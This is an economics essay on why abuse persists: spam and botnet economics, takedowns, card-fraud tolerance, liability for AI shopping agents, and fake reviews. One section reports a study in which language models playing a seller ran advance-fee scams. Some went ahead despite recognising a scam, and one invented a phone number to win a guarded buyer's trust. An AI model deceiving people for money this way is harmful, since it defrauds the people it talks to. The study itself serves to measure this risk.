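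A campaign pays if

messages sent × share delivered × sales per delivered message × profit per sale > total cost

Spammers usually work on commission for an affiliate program, a business that runs the online shop, takes payment and ships the goods. At a commission of 50%, the spammer earns about $49 per sale. One sale for every 2.95 million delivered messages then gives

347.6 million × 0.238 × (1 ÷ 2.95 million) × $49 ≈ $1,370

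At retail prices, renting a botnet to send the messages would have cost a little under $80 per million, or almost $28,000 for the campaign. That is about 20 times what the spammer would have earned. To break even, the spammer would have needed one sale for every 610,000 messages, but the campaign produced one for every 12.4 million.

Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The campaign used nearly the same mix of addresses as the one that spread Storm, including some that the malware had copied from infected computers. The owners' main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, and from that they estimated that the whole campaign could bring in sales of $3.5 million a year, half of it for the spammers. That is very little compared with the multibillion-dollar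 industry that sells protection against spam, so most of the harm in this case is the cost of defense.

The example also shows why the share of messages that are spam is a poor guide to the number of spammers. If the 1.5% estimate is right, one operator's campaign sent about 23 billion messages in under four weeks. Savage (2013) reports that revenue is similarly concentrated, with 10% of affiliates bringing in about 80% of a program's revenue.

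### What a better filter does

A better filter lets a smaller share of messages through. Suppose a botnet's owner pays $1 to send a million messages (an invented figure) and everything else is as in the Storm campaign.

| Share delivered | Income per million sent | Profit per million sent |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8% | $3.93 | $2.93 |
| 11.9% | $1.96 | $0.96 |
| 6.0% | $0.98 | −$0.02 |

Halving the delivery rate reduces profit by two thirds, but each extra message is still profitable, so the spammer has no reason to send fewer. To earn as much as before, the spammer would have to send three times as many messages, and 50% more would be delivered than before. Sending stops being profitable when the delivery rate falls to about 6%, and the rational volume then drops to zero. Spammers' costs differ, so steadily improving filters would drive out the least efficient spammers first.

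Early filters appear to have increased the volume of spam. Kanich and colleagues recount that blacklists of known spam machines pushed spammers to build large botnets, while filters that scanned message text led them to vary each message and send more. But spam per legitimate message has fallen sharply since 2009. The calculation predicts such a fall once filters are good enough to make many campaigns unprofitable. Action against botnets and other changes came in the same years, so the timing alone can't show how much of the fall is due to filters.

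The calculation depends on average delivery across all recipients, which limits what any one provider can achieve. If 94% of addresses had perfect filters and the rest had none, the campaign would still roughly break even. Sales to the other 6% would keep spam machines connecting to the protected majority's mail servers.

### The payment bottleneck

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something spammers would find harder to replace than a blocked machine. They bought from shops selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software to trace what it takes to turn a message into money, from the website to the bank that accepts the customer's payment. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that the team paid no affiliate program more than $277, and that almost every settled purchase led to delivery of goods. Since customers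 mostly got what they ordered, the victims were the owners of infected computers and everyone who had to filter or delete the messages.

Closing web hosts would have achieved little, because most hosts that dealt with spammers served only a few affiliate programs. Far fewer banks were involved, and three of them handled the payments for 95% of the spam in the study. A single bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of the team's own purchases. A shop can move to a new server quickly, but if it loses its bank, it has to persuade another to accept an obviously risky client.

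According to Discover magazine, the researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts, much as they already blocked some gambling payments. Owners of drug and software brands later placed test orders to identify a shop's bank, then complained through the card networks. Banks closed many of the accounts, and some shops stopped taking cards or shut down.

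This approach is powerful because the shops' margins were modest. In Savage's breakdown, direct costs take 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If direct costs vary with sales and indirect costs stay fixed, a program can lose 56% of its sales before it makes a loss. A filter that halves sales would leave it in business, whereas losing its only bank would stop all card sales at once.

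Pressure on banks works only against spam that sells something by card. It doesn't affect phishers who steal passwords or scammers who ask for direct transfers, and some spammers may have switched to phishing or scams when card sales became harder. Spam was already moving that way in 2008, when Kaspersky noted less advertising of real products and more criminal content, and linked the change to the economic crisis.

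### Takedowns and recoveries

Shutting down a botnet's control servers is a rough test of why spam persists, because it removes many exploiters at once without changing the rest of the system. In November 2008, internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several botnets. Spam fell by 70%, according to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year based on a business filtering service that handled more than 2 billion connections a day. Converge Digest reported that by late January, eleven weeks later, spam had risen 156% from its low, which put it at about 77% of its earlier level.

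Cisco's IronPort division counted a smaller fall, from 200 billion messages a day to 100–120 billion. In early 2009 it counted 140–150 billion, or 70–75% of the earlier volume. The two companies' estimates of the recovery are close, even though they differ on the size of the fall. The following year was also the worst in Kaspersky's series, so the shutdown seems to have reduced spam for only a few months.

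Dutch police closed 143 control servers of the Bredolab botnet in October 2010 and estimated that it had included nearly 30 million computers. Kaspersky recorded an immediate fall of 8 to 9 percentage points in spam's share of email before spam revived. If spam had been 80% of email and legitimate mail held steady, a drop of 8.5 points would mean 37% fewer spam messages. The combined effect of that year's operations against botnets lasted longer. Kaspersky credited them with a considerable decrease in spam, which averaged 80.3% of email in 2011.

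Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and rented out access to infected computers, stayed offline for longer. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021 and later used them to remove the malware from infected machines. Emotet returned that November, when another criminal network began installing the malware on computers it already controlled.

More recent operations have mostly targeted networks that steal passwords or control computers remotely, so their effect on spam is harder to see. In November 2025 the international police operation Endgame took down 1,025 servers behind three such networks. Spam's share of email reached its high for the year in the same month, which suggests that much of today's spam comes from elsewhere. It doesn't mean that the operation failed, since sending spam was not these networks' main business.

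How fast a botnet recovers probably depends on what the takedown leaves behind. The McColo shutdown cut off the botnets' controllers but left the computers infected, so operators who reconnected to them could resume quickly. Infected computers can also send spam that recruits new ones, as Storm's did. About one in every 265,000 of Storm's fake postcard messages led someone to run the program, and Kanich and colleagues estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. If machines stayed infected for 20 days on average, that would sustain a botnet of 70,000 to 170,000. A takedown that removes the infected machines as well as the servers also removes most of this recruiting spam. The botnet then has to regrow from very little or get outside help, as Emotet did.

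### Why removal doesn't end it

A balance of entry and removal fits this record better than an advantage exploiters gain from being rare. Removal is already fast. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half of those orders. The botnet continued to operate because new machines kept arriving and many mail servers didn't use the blacklist.

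If spammers earn most when they are few, a purge should raise the survivors' earnings. The clearest evidence comes from a related trade. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, worked out how to recognize such accounts, and helped Twitter suspend millions of them. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately after the purge, 90% were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the figure was 50%. The merchants had restored much of their supply, yet their prices had not changed. A shortage would normally raise prices, so there is little sign that scarcity brought the sellers back. Two weeks in one market is limited evidence, though, and a price increase might have driven away customers who had just received suspended accounts.

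Unlike the buyers in the inspection game, mail providers have no reason to stop checking when spam becomes rare, because filtering one more email costs almost nothing. Being rare may still give spammers a weaker advantage, because recipients who seldom see a scam could be easier to fool and filters have fewer recent examples to learn from.

Removing infected machines faster will reduce spam but not end it, as long as new machines are easy to infect. The long decline in spam since 2009 is encouraging because it shows that an open system can reduce abuse substantially while staying open to strangers.

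### Attacks that don't pay, and what AI changes

Far more people are vulnerable to fraud than fraudsters reach. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, have argued that most possible attacks never happen because they would lose money on average, even though some targets would fall for them. Suppose one person in 1,000 would lose $70 to a certain scam, and each conversation costs the scammer $1 in labor. The scammer would spend about $1,000 talking to people to find the one victim and steal $70.

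Herley used similar reasoning to explain why some scammers claim to be from Nigeria. Most people recognize the story, so skeptics don't reply and the scammer spends time only on those likely to pay. Both arguments depend on conversations taking up a lot of the scammer's time. If they took almost none, scams that had never been worth running would become profitable, and scammers could tell more believable stories without losing much time to skeptics.

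*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether language models can supply this labor cheaply. Ten models played a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, usually $70 or half of it. The instructions never used the word "scam" or any trick to bypass the models' safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, in one of four characters from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%.

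Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time, while Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. In 133 conversations, the seller recognized a possible scam and took the money anyway. The three less suspicious buyers paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller played along. The guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in 21%. Some sellers got around this demand for proof by inventing an identity. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

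Running both sides of the 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, a $70 scam breaks even on conversation costs if one target in about 4,600 pays, compared with one in 70 when a conversation costs $1. A real scammer would also need marketplace accounts that survive moderation and a way to collect the money. These requirements may now be the main obstacle, which would make control over accounts and payments more important.

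The experiment is much weaker evidence about success. The buyers were language models that Squire had designed to be persuadable, and their instructions mentioned a simulation, so the 61% can't be used to estimate how often people would pay. Squire notes that earlier work, including an experiment on human subjects, showed that models can write convincing phishing emails, but persuading someone to click is easier than persuading them to pay.

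Total phishing volumes don't yet show a clear surge that AI would explain. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of phishing, counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1% on the previous quarter (APWG, 2026). June's total was the highest monthly figure since April 2023, but 29% below that month's. Reported email campaigns more than doubled in the same quarter, to 83,951, after an equally large fall. Some of that movement may come from reporting, because mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing messages to the group.

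Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in phishing emails at the end of the third quarter. CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026) reports findings from the Russian provider Yandex 360 that spammers increasingly replaced mass mailings with small, targeted ones in the first half of 2026. This change in tactics may matter more than the total number of emails. Making emails easier to write would encourage it, but so would better filters against bulk mail.

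Defenders can use cheap AI conversation too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) examines AI agents that pose as victims to keep scammers talking and collect information about them. If nine out of ten apparent victims were such agents, a scammer's income per conversation would fall by 90%. The scammer would then have to screen out the decoys, and the paper predicts that each side will keep improving its agents in response to the other. The paper also cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

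AI agents that shop for their owners could make fraud more profitable by being easier to fool. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on simulated scam sites. The agents fell for credential phishing 7% of the time, shops that never deliver 31%, and investment fraud 34%. In 45% of the cases where a site deceived them, they had mentioned a specific warning sign before going ahead. When a site directed the payment to a private individual, they paid in 22% of cases. That is about a thousand times the rate a scammer would need to break even when taking $70 from each victim and spending 1.5 cents on each conversation.

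## Payment card fraud and the choice to tolerate some of it

Stricter checks on card payments drive away honest customers, whereas filtering one more email costs a mail provider almost nothing. Shops and banks therefore let some doubtful payments through and write off the losses. The exploiter is usually a buyer who pays with stolen card details and keeps the goods. Banks compare the losses with total customer spending every year, so the record is unusually good.

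### A steady rate while spending grew

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, gives losses on UK-issued cards in pounds and as a share of spending. The last column shows approximate spending, calculated by dividing the losses by that share. The table omits 2017 to 2019 because the published rates for those years would mean that spending jumped by about 40% in 2018 and fell back a year later, which is implausible.

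| Year | Fraud losses | Losses per £100 spent | Implied card spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £618m | 8.4p | £740bn |
| 2020 | £574m | 7.6p | £760bn |
| 2021 | £525m | 6.3p | £830bn |
| 2022 | £556m | 6.0p | £930bn |
| 2023 | £551m | 5.8p | £950bn |
| 2024 | £593m | 6.0p | £990bn |
| 2025 | £595m | 5.7p | £1,040bn |

From 2021 to 2025 the rate stayed between 5.7p and 6.3p while spending grew by about a quarter. The rate has fallen by a third since 2016.

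Attempted fraud, which includes both the fraud that succeeded and the fraud that banks say they stopped, rose by about 20% in value between 2016 and 2025. Banks stopped 61% of the total in 2016 and 69% in 2025. The number of defrauded cards more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while the average loss fell from £339 to £158, so thieves took slightly less money but inconvenienced far more people. These figures don't measure the exploiter share, because one gang can use thousands of cards.

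The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank publish joint figures for the European Economic Area. nocash.ro's *Payment fraud reported by the industry across the EEA amounted to €4.3bn* (2024), which reproduces one of their announcements, puts card fraud at 0.026% of spending in the first half of 2022 and 0.031% a year later, about half the British rate. According to The Paypers, 0.015% of the number of card payments in early 2023 were fraudulent, so the average fraudulent payment was about twice the size of an ordinary one.

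The EBA (2025) reported a stable fraud rate of around 0.002% across all payment types in 2024, even though total fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. A rate rounded to one significant digit can look stable despite a change of that size, so the British series is better evidence that fraud has grown no faster than spending.

### Why a seller accepts a risky order

Suppose someone orders a games console that sells for $100 and costs the shop $97. An honest order earns the shop $3. If the card is stolen, its owner disputes the payment and the bank takes the $100 back from the shop, a forced refund known as a chargeback. The shop has then lost a $97 console. If p is the chance of fraud, accepting the order earns, on average,

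3(1 − p) − 97p = 3 − 100p

so it pays to accept whenever p is below 3%. In general, the cutoff is the seller's profit margin, (price − cost)/price. If each chargeback also brings a $20 fee, the console seller's cutoff drops to 2.5%. Without the fee, a company selling a $100 software license that costs $10 to supply should accept any order with less than a 90% chance of fraud.

The cutoff applies to the riskiest order worth accepting, and the average order is much safer. The next table divides 10,000 hypothetical orders into four risk groups and shows what each seller would gain or lose by refusing every order in a group.

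| Orders | Chance of fraud | Expected frauds | Console seller's gain from refusing | Software seller's gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.05% | 4.5 | −$26,550 | −$809,550 |
| 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 | −$2,250 | −$80,550 |
| 80 | 2% | 1.6 | −$80 | −$7,040 |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 | $340 | −$1,400 |

The console seller refuses only the last group, turning away 16 honest customers to stop four thieves. About 0.11% of the orders it accepts are fraudulent. The software seller faces the same customers and thieves and differs only in its margin. It accepts everyone, and about 0.15% of its orders are fraudulent.

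In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the payments writer Patrick McKenzie describes the same pattern among real businesses. Sellers of video games, streaming and software, whose margins often exceed 90%, tolerate far more fraud than sellers of Apple hardware or game consoles. The hardware sellers may hold every first order until they have spoken to the buyer.

### The best amount of fraud for the seller

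Most anti-fraud measures also affect honest customers. McKenzie notes that asking for a billing address helps a shop verify a card, but that removing fields from a checkout form almost always increases the share of visitors who buy. Requiring an account gives the shop a history to judge customers by, while allowing guest checkout increases both sales and fraud. Requiring every customer to first visit in person would keep out foreign fraud gangs, but also nearly everyone else who lives far away.

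Suppose each extra $1,000 a month a shop spends on screening halves the remaining fraud but also drives away honest customers who would have brought in $200 of profit.

| Spending on screening | Fraud losses | Profit lost on honest customers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $200 | $6,200 |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | $400 | $4,900 |
| $3,000 | $1,250 | $600 | $4,850 |
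| $4,000 | $625 | $800 | $5,425 |

The third $1,000 prevents $1,250 of fraud and costs $1,200 once lost customers are included, so it is barely worth spending. The fourth also costs $1,200 but prevents only $625. The shop therefore stops at $3,000 and tolerates $1,250 of fraud a month.

If spending can vary smoothly, let x be the amount spent, L(x) the fraud losses and R(x) the profit lost on honest customers. The shop minimizes x + L(x) + R(x), and the minimum comes where

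−L′(x) = 1 + R′(x)

The shop keeps spending on prevention until the next dollar would reduce fraud losses by just enough to cover that dollar and any profit the extra prevention drives away. Zero fraud is the best target only if each dollar spent removing the last of it still saves at least that much.

This is the reasoning behind McKenzie's claim that "the optimal amount of fraud is greater than zero." A fraud director who aimed for no fraud would be like a marketing director who aimed to spend nothing on marketing. *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, a later commentary by McKenzie, traces the idea to Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*, which calls fraud "an equilibrium quantity" because an economy has to choose how much checking to do.

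The tolerated level of fraud falls when screening gets cheaper. If each step in the example cost $400 instead of $1,000, the fourth would cost $600 including lost customers and prevent $625 of fraud, so the shop would take it and halve its remaining fraud. Better detection could explain why the British rate has fallen slowly since 2016 without approaching zero. The national figures can't confirm this explanation, because a balance between new thieves and blocked cards could also produce a slowly falling rate.

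### When someone else bears the loss

A shop that minimizes its own costs has no reason to count anyone else's. If others bore half of the fraud losses in the screening example, the third $1,000 of screening would save the shop only $625, so it would stop at $2,000 and fraud would double to $2,500 a month. If others bore all of the losses, the shop would spend nothing and fraud would be $10,000 a month. McKenzie accepts a version of this objection. He sees a role for regulation where companies can "spend other people's risk budgets", and gives identity theft as the example.

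Even a shop that pays for every stolen console doesn't bear all the harm from fraud. Its customers spend time replacing their cards, and the thieves may use the money to harm others. If those harms came to another dollar for each dollar stolen, the fourth $1,000 would prevent $1,250 of total harm and be worth spending. The best level of fraud for society would then be $625, half of what the shop chooses. The objection lowers the right amount of fraud considerably, but not to zero.

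Liability rules decide how much of the loss the operator bears. McKenzie describes how this works for a stolen credit card in the United States. The law limits the cardholder's share to $50, and banks nearly always waive even that. The card network's rules then let the cardholder's bank recover the money from the shop's payment processor, which recovers it from the shop. Most shops absorb the cost as a routine expense, like rent. Lawyers and courts almost never get involved. This arrangement has much in its favor, because the loss falls on the business that could have refused the order.

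Card networks also penalize merchants whose fraud or chargebacks exceed a set threshold. This matters most for sellers with high margins, who would otherwise have little reason to refuse anyone. If a network set its threshold at 0.12% of orders (an invented figure), the software seller in the earlier example, at 0.15%, would exceed it. The seller could get back under the threshold by refusing the 20 riskiest orders, but would do so only if the penalty were larger than the $1,400 in lost profit. A threshold gives sellers already below it no added reason to prevent fraud, even if they could do so cheaply.

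A customer who is tricked into making a bank transfer has authorized the payment, so the protection that covers stolen cards doesn't apply. Customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to fraudulent transfers in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*.

Britain has tried moving that loss to banks, which since late 2024 have had to refund most victims of transfer scams. The rule excludes payments to overseas accounts, and Which? gives the refund limit as £85,000. UK Finance reports that banks refunded 88% of the losses the rule covered in its first year. When losses outside the rule are included, victims got back £354.3 million of the £576.4 million stolen in 2025, or 61%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

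Transfer scams rose by 19% in 2025, although they should have fallen if liability alone set the level of fraud. The rise came from scams in which customers pay the person they intended to pay and get nothing for it. These grew by 35% to £437 million, and a bank can't easily tell whether an investment or a romance is real. Scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, for example by sending a house buyer false account details for a solicitor, fell from roughly £160 million to about £139 million. Banks have good tools against these, such as checking that the name matches the account.

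Liability therefore seems to reduce fraud only as far as the liable party can detect it. The evidence covers little more than a year, and some of the investment scams that victims reported in 2025 began long before the rule. UK Finance also concludes that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost, because two thirds of transfer scams start online. Its members would benefit from that change, but the shop example supports the same conclusion, since a platform that bears none of the loss from fraudulent advertisements has little reason to pay for removing them.

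### When one channel gets safer

A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy, and UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the adoption of chips. Annual losses from this fraud dropped from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2021, and were at the same level in 2025. Most of the remaining counterfeit cards are used in countries whose shops and cash machines don't yet use chips.

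The chip protects a payment only if a terminal reads it, so it doesn't help when a thief types stolen details into a website. Remote purchases, mostly online, accounted for £423.5 million of British card fraud in 2025, or 71% of the total. Some fraud probably moved there from counterfeiting, but when counterfeit losses fell between 2016 and 2021, remote losses also fell slightly, from £432.3 million to £412.5 million, although the number of cards involved rose by 69%. The growth of online shopping would have attracted thieves even without the chip.

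Europe responded to online fraud with strong customer authentication, which asks buyers for two proofs of identity, such as a password and a one-time code sent to their phone. The Paypers reports that payments using it have lower fraud rates than those that don't, especially for cards. Fraud has persisted where the rules are weaker. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that the card fraud rate is 17 times higher for cross-border payments, and A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests that thieves may be exploiting payments exempt from authentication.

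British figures give a more detailed view of the movement between channels.

| Losses in the UK | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | £412.5m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £77.2m | £104.0m | £109.8m |
| Cards or accounts obtained with stolen identities | £26.3m | £79.1m | £54.0m |
| Transfers that victims authorized | £583.2m | £459.7m | £576.4m |

Remote fraud fell by £52 million between 2021 and 2023, while fraud using stolen identities rose by £53 million. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since people were also returning to shops after the pandemic and losing more cards there. Remote fraud then rose again because, according to UK Finance, criminals learned to trick customers into revealing their one-time codes. The criminals use these codes to make purchases or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The codes still limit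 the damage, and the average value of a remote fraud fell from £300 to £132 in a decade.

In a different scheme, the thief advertises a discounted product on social media. When a customer pays for it, the thief orders the product from a real shop with somebody else's card and has it delivered to the customer, who then has no reason to complain. The shop discovers the fraud only when the cardholder disputes the charge.

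Prevention still helps despite these shifts. A thief who has to persuade someone to read out a code needs more time per victim than one who can copy a card, and British losses have fallen relative to spending. But a fall in losses in one channel overstates the benefit if some of the same thieves have moved to another. Total losses across cards and transfers are a better measure, and in Britain they were 6% higher in 2025 than in 2020.

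### When an AI agent does the buying

Customers' protection from fraud is much less certain when their AI agent buys from a fake shop than when their card is stolen, because they gave the agent permission to use the card. In the United States, limits on a customer's liability for unauthorized debit and other electronic payments may not apply when the customer gives payment details to another person who then makes purchases the customer didn't intend. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that customers may likewise be liable for their agents' mistakes.

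Card networks offer more protection than the law requires, including chargeback rights, and charge merchants fees to fund it. The association worries that agents looking for the lowest price may send payments through newer systems, some of them based on cryptocurrency, that have lower fees but offer less protection. The x402 payments that an agent can't reverse would be an example. A customer might save a few cents on each purchase for months before discovering that they can't get a refund.

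Several large US banks have since told customers that they must bear the loss themselves. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports on one such notice, and Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) lists Citi, PNC and Citizens as taking the same position. Regulators are examining whether such policies are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

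The banks have a reasonable case. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. In that case, the bank can't easily tell whether the agent was deceived or the customer just regrets the purchase. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* add that banks built their defenses for humans, not for software using a customer's own credentials.

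The case against them is that customers can do little to prevent the loss. Web-browsing agents often fell for fake shops in the ScamWorld tests, and an ordinary customer has no way to measure or reduce that risk. The developer could make the agent harder to fool, and the bank could block payments to suspicious shops. If neither bears the loss, both will tend to spend too little on preventing it, for the same reason as the shop that could pass on its fraud losses.

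Agents could also raise the level of fraud that shops tolerate, even if no agent is deceived. Fraud software looks for human habits, such as mouse movements and the path a visitor takes through a site. Chargebacks911, a company that sells help with disputed payments, argues in Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose costly blind spot in fraud prevention* that honest purchases by agents therefore risk looking like attacks. In the screening example, if blocking such purchases raised the honest profit lost at each step from $200 to $400, the third step would cost $1,400 and prevent $1,250 of fraud. The shop would stop a step earlier, and fraud would double.

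AI agents still account for a small share of shopping, but that share is growing quickly. The British retailer John Lewis said that the share of searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The article reports that six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) jointly warned on September 22, 2026 that AI shopping technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They also said that customers didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to turn to if something went wrong.

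Two of the risks the banks described would weaken cards' existing protections. An agent may ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites, or it may steer the customer toward a payment method with weaker safeguards. The banks proposed telling sellers and banks when an agent is involved in a purchase, making agents' decisions more transparent, and protecting customers' data better. The proposals Reuters lists don't settle who should pay when an agent is deceived. Disclosure would still be useful, because banks could then measure fraud on agents' purchases separately and decide where spending caps or verified agent identities are worth their cost.

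## Ratings and fake reviews in online marketplaces

A buyer who can't reverse a payment has to judge the seller before paying. On large online marketplaces, most buyers do this by checking earlier customers' ratings. Buyers tend to avoid sellers with low scores, so a seller with a high score risks losing business if it cheats. How much it has to lose depends mainly on how long it expects to stay in business.

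### When honesty pays

Take the seller from the inspection game, who earns $1 from an honest sale and another $1 by cheating. This time buyers can't inspect the goods, but they can see the seller's record, and nobody buys from a seller known to have cheated. Let δ be the discount factor, which here is the chance that a seller in good standing goes on to make another sale. Such a seller can expect δ/(1 − δ) further sales. If an honest sale earns w and cheating adds g, honesty pays when

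wδ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

If δ is 0.9, the seller expects nine more sales worth $9 in total, and would lose money by giving them up for an extra $1. If δ is below 0.5, the seller expects less than one more sale and earns more by cheating.

Buyers usually learn about a cheat only after a delay. If a seller can complete L sales before the first bad rating appears, a dishonest one will cheat on all of them, and the condition becomes

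δ^L ≥ g/(w + g)

| Chance of another sale (δ) | Further sales expected | Longest delay at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 sale |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 sales |
| 0.99 | 99 | 68 sales |
| 0.999 | 999 | 692 sales |

Bad ratings have to appear much sooner to keep sellers honest when cheating is more profitable. If cheating added $10 instead of $1, a seller who expected 99 more sales would stay honest only if the first bad rating appeared within nine sales.

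Ratings do not deter a seller from cheating on a sale it knows is its last, which is why the language-model sellers in the simulated market described earlier all planned to cheat at the end.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

Sellers with better records usually charge more, but they may also write better listings or stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these effects with the help of John Swanson, a coauthor and established dealer in vintage postcards. His eBay account had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own account and which under one of seven new ones. Buyers got the same service from all eight accounts.

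In the 198 usable pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, the team estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from Swanson's earlier customers, who bid more often on the established account's lots than on the new accounts' lots.

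A premium of $1.20 can deter only a limited amount of theft. Suppose a new account had to accept the lower price for its first 100 sales (an invented figure). Starting again under a new name would then cost a seller about $120. A seller who took payment for $15 lots and shipped nothing could make that much from eight buyers, so stealing from more than eight before changing names would be profitable.

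In a second experiment, the team gave some of its new accounts one or two negative ratings by buying lots from them and complaining that the goods were not as described. In 35 more pairs, accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and accounts without them sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate penalty.

Buyers had good reason to care about those ratings. Resnick and colleagues looked at eBay sales from one day in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers with a clean record got a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of these sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had one. The team's best guess is that most bidders looked only at the net score on the listing page, which one negative rating barely changes. eBay started showing the percentage of positive ratings in 2003, and a study the team cites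 found that negative ratings affected prices only after that change. The earlier display was therefore part of the reason negative ratings had not affected prices before.

### Dissatisfied buyers who stay silent

Almost every seller on eBay has good ratings. Using eBay's internal data, the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found in 2015 that the median seller had 100% positive ratings, even though buyers complained to eBay far more often than they left negative ratings. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all its sales instead of by all its ratings, so that a sale with no rating counts against the seller. This lowered the average from about 99% to 64%. When eBay ranked sellers who did well on this measure higher in the search results of randomly chosen buyers, those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

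One reason eBay buyers stayed silent about bad sales was fear of retaliation, since buyers and sellers used to rate each other. Sellers could also pay buyers to stay silent. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a buyer who, after a sale went wrong, received a check for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. Airbnb guests also withheld criticism. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues found in 2017 that 20% of guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still gave a favorable public rating.

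Silence weakens the incentive to be honest in a simple way. If only a fraction r of cheated buyers leave a bad rating, and buyers see each one immediately, honesty pays when

r × further sales expected × w ≥ g

If cheating a buyer adds as much profit as an honest sale brings, a seller who expects nine more sales stays honest only if at least one in nine cheated buyers complains. For a seller who expects 99 more sales, one in 99 is enough. Ratings can therefore restrain established sellers even if most victims say nothing, but a much larger share of victims must complain to restrain sellers who may soon leave.

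### How sellers buy good reviews

Sellers can also pay for good ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between March and October 2020, about 23 groups were active on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. A recruit bought the product on Amazon at the normal price, posted a five-star review, and got a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product on Amazon, the site marked the review as a verified purchase.

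Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting in these groups. These products didn't look suspicious. When the team first saw them in the groups, they had an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised that average. Only about 8% had no reviews.

A fake review costs the seller less than the refund, because Amazon pays the seller most of the sale price. The seller's net cost is the cost of making the product plus Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. Suppose two products sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other, which is better, costs $20. With an 8% commission, a fake review costs the first seller about $19 and the second about $24, while a genuine sale earns them $8 and $3 respectively. The first seller therefore needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for each fake review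 and the second needs 8.1, so fake reviews pay off more easily for products that are cheap to make relative to their price.

After recruiting began, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20. The improvement in ratings faded within two to four weeks, and sales declined once recruiting stopped. The share of one-star reviews then rose, and two months later it was above 20% for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. A good new product that needed only a few reviews to get started should have kept its high ratings, so this pattern suggests that most of the sellers were promoting poor products.

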